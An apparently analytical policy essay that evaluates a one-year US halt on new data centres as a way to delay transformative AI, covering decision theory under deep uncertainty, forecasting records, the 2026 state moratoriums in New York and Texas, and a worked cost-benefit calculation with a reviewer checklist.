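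Mogensen combines this with the maximality rule, which forbids an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. The halt in the first section had a net value of $0.8 trillion when avoiding catastrophe was worth $1,000 trillion. Suppose the effects in the table could raise or lower the chance of an equally bad future by up to 0.1 percentage points. That would change the halt's value by up to $1 trillion in either direction, putting it between −$0.2 trillion and +$1.8 trillion, so the rule would permit either the halt or refusing it. If the effects could change the chance by only 0.05 percentage points either way, the halt would be worth at least $0.3 trillion, and the rule would forbid refusing it.

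Unforeseeable effects leave an evaluator clueless only if they are large compared with the effects she can foresee. Mogensen thinks they usually are, because even a tiny change in the risk of extinction can outweigh everything else if future people count as much as people alive today. He admits that he can't prove a rational person's probabilities must be so spread out, and that his argument rests largely on intuition. He also says he is inclined to believe the usual charity rankings that his argument puts in doubt.

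Being clueless between two options is different from finding them equally good. Someone choosing between two identical job offers would take whichever added a $100 bonus. But in the example with the wider range, making the halt $0.1 trillion cheaper raises its worst value from −$0.2 trillion to −$0.1 trillion, so the rule still permits either choice.

### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is to choose a probability anyway. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) describes this as doing the calculation and picking the option that comes out best. Greaves concedes that this may be correct in the end, while Mogensen calls it naive. The argument for it is that a government has to do something, and a minister who refuses to name a probability still acts as if she had one. The difficulty is that two competent analysts could choose different probabilities and recommend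 opposite policies, and neither could show the other to be wrong.

An Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, objects to a different part of the argument. It argues that high stakes nobody can foresee do not undermine ordinary judgments of expected value, and that the question of what matters comes before whether we can track it. If a year's delay would in fact ruin the next thousand years, that would be bad, however little anyone could have known.

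Greaves points out that people choose careers and decide whether to have children without any idea of the total consequences, and few of them are paralysed by it. Perhaps it would be just as odd to be paralysed by a decision about charity. But the comparison is weaker for AI policy, because a mistake there could affect eight billion people and be harder to reverse than taking the wrong job.

The most useful reply for an evaluator is that some long-run effects are foreseeable enough to act on. Nobody can predict what people will do in the year 3000, but if everyone dies in 2035, there will be no people then. Anyone who expects the future to be good on balance can therefore conclude that extinction would make it worse. This shows that avoiding catastrophe is valuable, but not whether a given delay makes catastrophe less likely.

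Cluelessness is also no reason to favour the status quo, although opponents of a policy sometimes cite its unknown consequences as a reason to reject it. If nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a halt, nobody can foresee those of faster permits or of leaving the law alone either.

The problem also depends on the moral standard. A finance ministry that discounts at 3 percent can ignore most of the table, while a total utilitarian's decision depends entirely on whether the range for the total change in risk includes zero.

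### How long an influence lasts

Even if a policy improves the future, later events may undo the improvement. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* calculates how much this matters by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, while work on reducing existential risk would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

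He deliberately makes that second effect tiny. Suppose all of humanity's work over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by 1 percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The benefit then lasts until something makes it irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. If such events happen at a rate of *r* per year, the chance that the benefit still exists after *t* years is e^(−rt). If humanity stays on Earth with its present population and welfare, about 6 billion years of healthy life per year, the expected benefit is roughly

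**2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion / r**

This exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or about one such event every 83 million years. If humanity settles other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the resources it can use grow with the cube of time, and the limit rises to 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

| One event that undoes the effect every | Value compared with the health programmes, if humanity stays on Earth | If humanity settles space |
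|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0000012 times | 0.0000012 times |
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 times | 0.00034 times |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 million years | 0.012 times | 47 million times |
| 100 million years | 1.2 times | 449 billion times |

Tarsney warns against considering only the most likely row. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that such events happen only once in a million years. In that one-in-a-million case, work on existential risk is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes, so this case alone makes the work's expected value about 47 times theirs.

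Unlike a $1 million grant, a policy that moves AI's date might change the risk by tenths of a percentage point. If a halt lowers the risk by 0.2 points and loses at most one year of civilisation's value, it breaks even on Tarsney's Earth-bound model as long as *r*, the annual rate of events that would wipe out its effect, is below 0.002, or one event every 500 years. But if the halt has a 55 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.2 points and a 45 percent chance of raising it by as much, the expected fall is just 0.02 points. The halt then breaks even only if such events happen less than once every 5,000 years. For policies on AI's date, doubt about whether they raise or lower the risk can therefore reduce their expected value as much as the fading that Tarsney studies.

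Tarsney's model doesn't answer Mogensen, since it assumes precise probabilities throughout. It also doesn't cover the value of simply getting progress sooner, which Tarsney treats as a separate kind of strategy. The model is most useful for comparing the effects of one policy. For example, a halt might prevent extinction, and it might also lead to a new regulator. A later government can abolish the regulator, or might have created it anyway, so the evaluator should expect that effect to fade much sooner than the effect of preventing extinction.

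### Tiny probabilities of vast value

A one-in-a-million possibility decided the result of that calculation. Mogensen cites a more extreme calculation by Bostrom, in which lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer any chance of a gain, however small, to a certain, modest gain as long as the possible gain is large enough.

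*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. People who reject it have to turn down attractive trades, and they have to either rank similar gambles inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide the ranking. Their rankings also depend on remote events that no choice can affect, and they often don't rank gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more.

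A chain of trades shows the first drawback. Suppose you can save a thousand lives for certain. You would probably accept a 99 percent chance of saving ten thousand instead, and then a slightly smaller chance of saving a hundred thousand. If each trade multiplies the number of lives by 10 and the probability by 0.99, then after 2,000 trades you have about one chance in 540 million of saving anyone. To avoid ending up there, you have to refuse a trade that looks sensible.

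One way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on the total value of the world, so that each additional good life adds less than the one before. How much a million extra lives add then depends on how many good lives people have already lived, even in the remote past. A government deciding on a data-centre halt would therefore need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends an argument of this type against recent objections.

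The case for a cap is that without one, whoever imagines the largest payoff determines the recommendation. Nobody can tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from one of 10⁻³⁰, yet the recommendation may depend on the difference. One reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the chance of some of his scenarios might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, but he grants that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The chance that an evaluator has made a spreadsheet error is also far higher than one in a trillion.

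Tarsney describes one way to apply a cap. An evaluator removes the best and worst outcomes of each option up to some small probability, recalculates, and sees how much has to be removed before the ranking changes. The advantage of his $1 million grant might rest on probabilities of around 10⁻¹⁸ on a pessimistic view of the future, and 10⁻⁸ or more on an optimistic one. But any fixed cut-off causes trouble when small risks add up. The chance of dying on one car journey is well under one in a million. A driver who ignored it every time would never wear a seat belt, even though the lifetime risk is roughly 1 percent.

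The probabilities that matter most in AI policy aren't tiny. Supporting a halt because it would prevent a catastrophe in 2 cases out of 1,000 is no more fanatical than maintaining a fire brigade. The worry about fanaticism applies when the value of avoiding catastrophe includes very long futures, such as the earlier example's 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity lasts a billion years. Combined with a 0.2-percentage-point fall in risk, that benefit arrives in only 2 cases out of a million. An evaluator can calculate the result with and without it, and doesn't have to decide whether it should count if the policy passes both times. If the policy passes only when the billion years are included, the decision-maker should know that before voting.

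### How forecasts have turned out

The record of long-range forecasting that Tarsney surveys is discouraging. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasts, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out but stayed above it. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

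Forecasts of AI test results have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's scores a year later. They expected about 13 percent on competition mathematics problems, and the best system scored about 50. Their forecasts were also too low for a broad test of knowledge, but too high for recognising images altered to fool the system. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical superforecaster had expected this in 2035, and the typical expert in 2030.

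These cases suggest that forecasters expect AI to pass tests later than it does and to affect work sooner than it does. That would matter for a policy that changes when transformative AI arrives, because the dangers and the benefits may depend on different milestones. But a handful of well-known cases is weak evidence, since people remember the most embarrassing predictions.

Predictions of when transformative AI will arrive are harder to judge. Because it hasn't arrived, the only predictions we can already call wrong are those whose dates have passed, and all of them were too early. The record so far would therefore make forecasters seem to expect it too soon, even if most of their dates turn out to be too late. But we can see how much forecasts change. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in a similar survey a year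 later the date was 2047. The AI Futures Project's dates moved by years within a few months in 2026.

None of this tests the estimate an evaluator needs most, which is how much a policy changes the date transformative AI arrives. The best-known attempt to change that date was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop.

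| What people predicted | What followed |
|---|---|
| Laboratories wouldn't stop unless governments made them (Andrew Ng, AI researcher) | No leading laboratory announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company in July |
| A pause would simply benefit China (Eric Schmidt, former head of Google) | Untested, because there was no pause |
| Laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules (the signatories' hope) | Untested for the same reason |

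Sam Altman also said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. So even full compliance might have delayed OpenAI's next major system by less than six months.

The letter may have had other effects. The British government held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower progress in 2026, but nobody knows whether either would have happened without the letter. Bostrom feared that an unheeded warning would discredit the people who gave it, but that doesn't seem to have happened on any large scale. Someone evaluating the letter in advance should have thought a pause unlikely, and would still have no evidence today on whether a pause would have helped.

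### Rules for deciding

Analysts have several ways to avoid relying on one uncertain number. The halt from the first section illustrates how each works and can mislead. It costs $0.2 trillion in the near term, postpones benefits worth $1 trillion, and lowers the risk of a $1,000 trillion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points.

**Analysts can use ranges instead of point estimates.** If the fall in risk could be from −0.1 to 0.4 points, the net value of the halt lies between −$2.2 trillion and +$2.8 trillion. This range shows the uncertainty that a single estimate of $0.8 trillion leaves out. But analysts usually leave the least likely outcomes out of a range, and in Tarsney's model those outcomes account for most of the value.

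It helps to find the break-even point, which for the halt is a fall in risk of 0.12 points. A threshold this low is not evidence that the halt lowers the risk at all, though people may assume the halt must reach it because the number looks so small.

The evaluator can find where more research would help by changing one assumption at a time and seeing which change reverses the result. This can miss changes that reverse the result only in combination. For example, suppose the postponed benefits are worth $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, or avoiding catastrophe is worth $750 trillion instead of $1,000 trillion. With either change alone, the halt still gains $0.3 trillion, but with both it loses $0.2 trillion.

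**One rule is to prefer actions that are good under many views.** People who disagree about whether to slow AI down can often agree on outside evaluators or better safety tests. But the rule can also favour a bad compromise. Suppose a halt is worth 10 under one view and 0 under the other, faster permits are worth 0 and 10, and a half-measure is worth 4 under both. The half-measure never fails completely, but it isn't the best choice under either view. If the views are equally likely, its expected value is 4, compared with 5 for each of the others. The maximality rule also permits the half-measure, because neither alternative beats it under both views.

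Under the **best-worst-case rule**, the evaluator finds each option's lowest expected value across her set of probabilities and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Mogensen objects that this makes people act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, and that it can lead them to pay to avoid free information. The rule is especially misleading when she measures every policy against doing nothing. Doing nothing then scores zero under every assumption, while the halt scores −$2.2 trillion at worst, so she would reject the halt. She would reject faster permits for the same reason if they could do any net harm. To use the rule fairly, she also has to estimate how badly things could go without the policy.

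If these methods leave several options open, the government should consider related decisions together. Mogensen describes a problem from the philosopher Adam Elga in which someone is offered two bets on the same uncertain event. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the probability of the event could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, either bet alone might have a negative expected value, so the maximality rule allows the person to refuse each in turn and miss the certain gain. A legislature could make the same mistake if it rejected a safety programme in the spring because AI might be far off, then in the autumn rejected a plan to adopt new medicines faster because AI might be close, even if the two together would have left the country better off either way.

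## A worked evaluation: a one-year halt to new data centres

Suppose the United States approves no large new data centres for a year. Several states and many towns tried smaller versions of this in 2026, so there is some evidence about what such a halt would delay and cost. Most of the other inputs are guesses, labelled as assumed in the table below.

### The data-centre limits of 2026

On 14 July New York became the first state to act, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centres that would use more than 50 megawatts, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and schools, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). She cited electricity bills, water and noise. AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) notes that the state hadn't attracted the largest data centres, so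 the order probably delayed little. Maine's governor had vetoed a similar measure because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

Texas matters far more because about a quarter of the planned American AI build-out is there, according to Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres' water and power use and told regulators to connect no new ones to the grid until the audit was complete. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), he said he wanted affordable energy, a reliable grid and enough water for Texans. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott halted environmental permits as well.

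Abbott lost the election on 3 November. Permits resumed in mid-November, and SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But as of 28 November, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign that the grid pause had ended. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that 95 percent of projects had answered the audit by 3 December, but only six had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers. ERCOT's findings were due a week later.

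The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has pledged a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. Energy News Beat reports in *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* that she doubts she can stop projects the state has already approved.

Voters elsewhere also chose tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local measures on data centres decided by 4 November, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Georgia's governor-elect promised an immediate pause on new construction, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. A nationwide halt has supporters in both parties, including the Republican senator Josh Hawley, The Week reported in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*.

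Data centre projects were already being delayed and cancelled, and developers were adding fewer new plans. In the first quarter of 2026 they added 36 gigawatts of planned capacity, 19 percent less than in the previous quarter, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported by the American Public Power Association. Axios' *Future of Energy* noted that more than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in a single year were delayed. In Virginia, protests and lawsuits led a developer to abandon a 2,100-acre project in July, according to S&P Global. An evaluator should compare a halt with what would be built without one, since developers' announcements include many sites that would have opened late or never.

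### How far the halt would move the date

Jacobs reported in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the August order in Texas froze more than 1,800 projects requesting 474 gigawatts. That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. The total counts every request in ERCOT's queue, including many projects that would never have gone ahead. In September ERCOT put 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first study. KERA News reported in *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) that about 300 large data centres could face delays.

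*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the consultancy Rystad Energy, estimates that a new pause in Texas would delay about 3 gigawatts of capacity if it lasted until September 2027, and more than 10 if it lasted another year. With the longer pause, American capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177. Most of the delayed sites would open by the end of 2030. These estimates weight projects by how likely they are to go ahead.

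We can turn this into a change in AI's date with the earlier formula, which divides the logarithm of the lost computing power by the logarithm of its yearly growth. Using power capacity as a rough stand-in for computing power, and assuming that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the longer Texas pause delays AI by

**ln(177/170) / ln(15) = 0.015 years, or about five days**

A national halt would affect more capacity. Rystad Energy expects 121 gigawatts of new capacity from 2027 to 2030, of which 16 percent, or about 19 gigawatts, still needs approval. If all 19 gigawatts were missing at the end of 2029, the delay would be about two weeks. If AI would have used only half of the country's capacity but bore the whole loss, the delay would be about a month.

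The halt would have to be much stricter to delay AI by three months. Goldman Sachs expects American capacity to grow from 64 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 90 a year later, China National Radio reported. Suppose no data centre opened during that year, even if it already had its permits. If AI would have used half of the 90 gigawatts, and the missing 26 all came out of its share, the delay would be nearly four months, and building abroad might reduce it to three. A halt could have this effect if it also stopped finished data centres from connecting to the grid, as ERCOT's pause did. The rest of this evaluation uses three months as its central value, but two weeks is a better guess for a halt that covers only new approvals.

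Nobody has a good estimate of how much building would move abroad. The August order in Texas didn't cover sites outside ERCOT's grid or sites with their own power plants, and companies could also move to other states. A national halt would remove those options. Moving abroad may be harder, since Anthropic warned investors that American moratoriums could delay or prevent facilities it needs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*.

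The delay also depends on how companies use the computing power they still have. They could move chips from serving customers to research, in which case AI development would hardly slow down. But the economist Raghuram Rajan argues in Mint that if computing power is scarce, investors will make companies use more of it to earn money and less to develop new models.

### The inputs

Hindustan Times reports Goldman's estimate that AI investment accounts for 1.9 percent of American output, and one investor's guess that the election put 25 to 35 percent of the next year's construction at risk. If the halt removed about a quarter of AI investment and nothing replaced it, the country would lose roughly 0.5 percent of a year's income. That is about $150 billion, or $430 for each American.

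Estimates from the consultancy Capital Economics imply a smaller loss. It estimates that a 10 percent fall in AI spending would take about 0.1 percent off growth, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. At that rate, a 35 percent fall would take off about 0.35 percent. It also estimates that a 20 percent fall in share prices would take 1 percent off output, because households would spend less. Together, the two effects give a loss of about 1.4 percent, the high value in the table.

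Even 0.5 percent may be an overestimate, since developers would still build most of the delayed sites later. Analysts at Oxford Economics, quoted by CBS News, think slower construction wouldn't necessarily be bad for the economy.

| Input | Low | Centre | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term cost, as a share of a year's income | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% | Assumed, guided by the estimates above |
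| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $10 million | $16.5 million | US Department of Transportation's range; centre rounded |
| Delay after leakage | half a month | 3 months | 7 months | Assumed; low value from Rystad's data, high value from a year without any hardware growth |
| Deaths worldwide | | 170,000 a day | | Bostrom |
| Share of those deaths that AI would have prevented | 10% | 30% | 81% | Assumed |
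| Transition risk if AI arrived now | 5% | 10% | 50% | Assumed; Ord's estimate for this century is 10%, and McAleese chose 50% |
| Share of that risk that safety work removes each year | 2% | 5% | 20% | Assumed; the low value matches McAleese's guess |
| Background risk per year | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.5% | Low value from Ord's figures for nuclear war, the environment and nature; others assumed |
| Added chance that a less careful developer comes first | 0 | 0 | 5 points | Assumed |

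This evaluation sets side effects to zero, which leaves out the reasons Hochul and Abbott gave for their orders. If a halt kept electricity bills down or saved water, residents would benefit during the year, which would reduce the near-term cost. An evaluator working for a state government should estimate those gains, though they would have little effect on the results for the other two standards.

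### The break-even under three standards

**Residents, counting lost income only.** Each American loses $430. At $10 million per statistical life, the halt breaks even if it lowers each resident's risk of death by

**430 / 10,000,000 = 0.0043 percentage points**

That is about 1 in 23,000. The 0.004-point break-even makes a halt far too easy to justify, because it leaves out everything that AI would have brought residents three months sooner. In the earlier growth example, with risk aversion of 2, postponed income adds about $11,000 per resident to the cost if AI speeds up growth permanently, which raises the break-even to 0.12 points. If the faster growth lasts only ten years, postponed income adds about $6,000 and the break-even is 0.06 points.

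**Everyone alive today.** About 15.5 million people die worldwide in three months, or 0.19 percent of humanity. Only the deaths that AI would have prevented count against the halt. If AI would have prevented 30 percent of them, that is 4.7 million deaths, and the break-even is 0.057 percentage points.

**All people, future generations included.** For a total utilitarian who expects a billion usable years, three months is a tiny loss. The break-even is 0.000000025 points, so almost any net fall in existential risk would justify the halt. But this result depends on expecting humanity to last that long. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, as in Thorstad's example, the whole future is worth 500 years and the break-even is 0.05 points, nearly as high as for people alive today.

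At the central values, three more months of safety work would lower the transition risk from 10 to about 9.87 percent, a fall of 0.13 percentage points. Those months would also add 0.02 points of background risk, so the net fall is about 0.10 points.

The halt therefore passes all three tests, the first by a factor of more than 20 and the second by a factor of less than 2. But it narrowly fails if residents count postponed income and expect permanently faster growth.

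### Which inputs change the answer

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. All figures are in percentage points of risk. A total utilitarian with a billion-year horizon rejects the halt only if the net fall in risk is negative, so the table has no separate column for that standard.

| What changes | Net fall in risk | Break-even, residents | Break-even, everyone alive | Who should reject the halt |
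|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.057 | Nobody |
| Near-term cost is 1.4% of income | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.057 | Nobody |
| A statistical life is worth $7 million | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.057 | Nobody |
| Delay is half a month | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.009 | Nobody |
| Delay is 7 months | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.13 | Nobody |
| Residents also count postponed income | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.057 | Residents |
| AI would have prevented 81% of deaths | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.15 | People alive today |
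| Transition risk is 5% | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.057 | People alive today |
| Safety work removes 2% of the risk a year | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.057 | People alive today |
| Background risk is 0.5% a year | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.057 | People alive today |
| AI arrives before the missing sites would have opened | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | Residents |
| A less careful developer is 5 points likelier to come first | −0.15 | 0.004 | 0.057 | Everyone |

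Politicians and economists argue about the near-term cost more than any other input, but it hardly affects the result. Even if residents count only lost income, the halt would have to cost about 12 percent of a year's income before they should reject it.

The length of the delay also matters less than one might expect, because a longer delay gives safety researchers more time but postpones medical advances by just as much. The exception is a halt that causes no delay. A halt on approvals in 2027 mostly affects data centres that would have opened in 2028 or later. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, the country may bear the near-term costs of the halt without gaining any time before that milestone.

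Most of the other changes that reverse the result for people alive today concern risk. Safety work has to remove at least 3 percent of the transition risk each year for the halt to pass their test, and about 1 percent for it to pass the residents' test on lost income alone. Nobody knows the real rate well enough to say whether it is above or below these thresholds. Two pessimistic values together worsen the result more than either alone. If safety work removes only 2 percent a year and background risk is 0.5 percent, the halt raises the total risk by 0.06 points and fails all three standards.

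The last row of the table is the most worrying. Suppose the leading American companies would build a system with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a less careful developer would build one with a 15 percent risk. If the halt makes the less careful developer 5 percentage points more likely to build its system first, it adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 points of risk, more than twice the reduction in risk from the three-month delay. An increase of only 1 point in that developer's chance of being first would reverse the result for people alive today, and an increase of about 2 points would cancel the whole reduction in risk.

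Such an increase is easy to imagine. Rajan writes that Chinese models have consistently stayed only a few months behind the best American ones, so three months could be most of the lead. He still thinks the race is manageable, because American companies wouldn't stop all development and a permanent advantage for anyone seems unlikely. He adds that China might slow down too if it saw the United States doing so, which would lengthen the delay and reduce the risk from a less careful rival.

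But Rajan's argument is mainly about whether one side could permanently dominate the other. Someone worried about catastrophe needs to know who builds the first dangerous system and how carefully, and a lead of a few weeks could decide that. He also sees an advantage in a construction slowdown, which would let the supply of chips and memory catch up. That would hold down prices, but it could also create an overhang.

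### The same delay later or at a lower cost

A policy can pass every test and still be a poor choice if another policy does the same thing better. In Bostrom's terms, a halt on data centres mostly adds early time, when three months of safety work lower risk by 0.13 percentage points. At the rate used earlier for the first months after a dangerous system is ready, three months would lower a 10 percent risk by 2.6 points, to 7.4 percent.

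A law requiring a pause when a system reaches a specified capability level could therefore be worth much more than a halt on construction, provided a regulator could enforce it. The early halt makes more sense if nobody will be able to enforce such a law in time.

Cheaper policies could also produce a similar delay. Lifland estimated that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own research would delay the automation of white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Builders could keep working and customers would keep their services, so the country would avoid most of the $150 billion. The waiting period would still postpone new medicines, and the break-even for people alive today would hardly change. If AI speeds up research less than Lifland's model assumes, the halt might be a more reliable way to delay automation than the waiting period.

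The government could also spend the $150 billion directly on safety. Shulman and Thornley's package costs less than $400 billion and, by their cautious estimate, lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. At the same rate, $150 billion would buy a reduction of about 0.04 points. The halt gains about 0.05 points for people alive today after subtracting the deaths it causes, so the two are close. The package is mostly about disease, but it postpones nothing and is less likely to let a careless rival take the lead.

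States that mainly worry about electricity bills may be better served by rules on who pays for the grid than by a halt. From January, Virginia will require data centres to commit to 14-year contracts and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security. Rystad Energy expects such terms to have a more lasting effect than temporary pauses, especially on speculative projects. Texas regulators have drafted a standard contract under which large users would pay the full cost of their own connection, according to the National Law Review. A state can adopt these rules whatever it thinks about the date of transformative AI.

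### A checklist for reviewers

1. **Would the blocked projects really have gone ahead?** The Texas queue held 474 gigawatts, but Rystad expects a new pause until September 2027 to delay about 3. Using the queue would overstate the delayed capacity more than 150-fold.
2. **Does the evaluation separate the length of the policy from the delay to AI?** If we treated the one-year halt as a one-year delay, we would count 62 million deaths during the wait instead of 15.5 million.
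3. **Is the delay the same for costs and benefits?** A full year of safety work would lower the risk by about 0.5 points. Setting that against three months of postponed medicine would make the halt look four times as good as it is.
4. **Are postponed benefits included?** Leaving them out lowers the residents' break-even from as much as 0.12 points to 0.004.
5. **Are falls in share prices kept out of the total?** A 20 percent fall in the S&P 500 would be about $13 trillion, or $37,000 per American. Adding it to lost output would raise the residents' break-even from 0.004 to nearly 0.4 points.
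6. **Is the fall in risk a net figure?** Safety work alone gives 0.13 points. Subtracting background risk leaves 0.10, and a modest shift towards less careful developers makes the total negative.
7. **Can a reader tell which inputs are assumptions?** The three-month delay would need a halt much stricter than any in 2026. Presented as a finding, it would hide the fact that the best available data suggest about two weeks for a halt on approvals alone.
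8. **Does the evaluation compare the policy with its best alternative?** Compared with doing nothing, the halt passes at the central values. A waiting period for new models might cause the same delay and save most of the $150 billion.
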